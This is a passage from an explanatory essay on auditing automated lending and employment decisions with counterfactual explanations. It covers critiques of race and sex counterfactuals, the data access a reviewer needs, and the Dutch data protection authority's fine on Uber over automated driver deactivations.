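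The reviewer needs ordinary statistics to find this kind of disadvantage. She would compare refusal rates between the groups as a whole, then between members of different groups who have similar incomes and debts, and check whether approved borrowers from each group repay equally often. Counterfactuals can help her interpret a gap. If many of them change the applicant's address to one outside the district, she knows which variable to question.

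Neither method shows that the data are right or that the system's aim is reasonable. Every counterfactual about the missed payment assumes that the payment was late and that the bank should count it. If an earlier lender was quicker to report late payments by some groups than by others, an explanation based on those reports would be valid, but the decision could still be unjust.

### Changing someone's race or sex

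Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argued in 2021 that researchers use counterfactuals about social categories too freely. A person's race can affect where she grew up, what work she found and how lenders treated her before, so it couldn't change while the rest of her life stayed the same. This makes it unclear who "the same person, but of another race" would be, and a statement about that person may be neither true nor false. Kasirzadeh and Smart think anyone who makes such a statement should at least say what they take the category to be and what they are holding constant.

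The Adult case study by von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrates the problem. They used a causal model to estimate what people's records would have been if they had belonged to other groups, then looked for the action that required the least effort for each version. One person's record as a younger American man showed some college education, and the recommendation was to finish professional school and work for a private employer, with an effort score of 6.2. As a younger man of another nationality, the same person had only a high-school education, and the recommendation was to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week, with a score of 64.2. The difference is alarming, but the second record is hypothetical and comes from equations that assume nationality influences education in a particular way.

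One reply is that many reviews need only a much narrower statement, such as "The model would have approved this application if the sex column had contained the other value." This statement is about an entry in a record, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The Finnish borrower's explanation was of this kind. Similarly, a test that changes only the name on a job application shows how the system responds to a name and doesn't require a theory of what race is.

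Defenders of causal measures can also reply that publishing a causal graph lets others challenge its assumptions. Someone who doubts that nationality affects education can remove the arrow between them in the graph and repeat the calculation. This addresses the complaint about hidden assumptions, but not the doubt about whether the imagined person makes sense.

Comparing how much real men and real women would have to change, on average, to get a different outcome avoids the problem. For most reviews, that comparison and the test of changing a single entry should be enough. The objection is most serious for the individual test of fair recourse, which requires the imagined person. A reviewer could still calculate the test under several causal graphs, but she shouldn't base a finding of discrimination on it alone.

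### The access a reviewer needs

What a reviewer can establish depends on what the bank lets her use:

| The reviewer can use | What she can establish |
|---|---|
| The model's decisions on records she makes up | Whether a recorded fact affects a decision, and whether a particular record has recourse |
| Also a random sample of real applications | How many people have no recourse, and how costs differ between groups |
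| Also repayment records | Whether approved borrowers from each group repay equally often |
| Also internal documents and interviews | Who made the decisions, and why the bank chose these variables |

She also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. MISOB can train a model without that information, but Barrainkua and colleagues point out that nobody can measure a disparity without it. If the bank doesn't record race, the reviewer may have to ask a sample of applicants for theirs or use another source.

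A model's owner can influence what its explanations show, by accident or on purpose. The reviewer should therefore run her own search for counterfactuals instead of accepting a file of finished explanations. She should use a copy of the model that the bank can't change during the review, and check that the copy reproduces decisions already in the log.

Explanations can also reveal information about a model and the people in its data. That is a good reason to have the reviewer work on a secure system and publish only totals, but a weak reason to refuse her access. She can answer some questions without even running the model. Suppose the records that a loan applicant could reach include 3% of all the borrowers in a dataset who repaid. Kothari and colleagues prove that any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 3% of the borrowers who repaid must approve at least one of those records. If the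 reviewer knows that the model's error rate for these borrowers is below 3%, she can confirm that the applicant has recourse.

### What the regulator examined at Uber

The results above come from researchers' tests on public or simulated data, so they don't show how a regulator would use these methods on a working system. Barrainkua and colleagues cite independent audits of two public systems, COMPAS and VioGén, the system Spain uses to assess the risk of gender-based violence, as evidence of unfairness and of limited ways to contest a decision. They don't say the audits used counterfactuals.

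In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it had deactivated drivers' accounts. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French data protection authority, the case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud and deactivated others with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, which cost drivers their income.

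According to the law firm Hunton, the authority also found that Uber had given drivers too little information about the automated decisions, and Uber has since changed its practices. Uber disputes the findings and has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that a person reviewed such cases (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

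Counterfactuals would not have settled the main dispute, which was whether employees or the software made the decisions. A driver might have learned that a rating of 4.6 would have kept his account open, but that would be true whether or not an employee had looked at his case. To find out who decided, an investigator needs records of what employees saw, how long they spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software.

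Counterfactuals could have answered other questions, such as how far each driver's rating fell short and whether some groups of drivers fell short more often, but not whether passengers' ratings were fair. There might also have been too few drivers to compare groups. Sterling reports that Uber said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. If these drivers split evenly into two groups, a difference of less than about 17 percentage points between them could be chance. The authority didn't need such a comparison to find a breach, because the rule it applied concerns how a company makes a decision, even if the decision affects only one driver.
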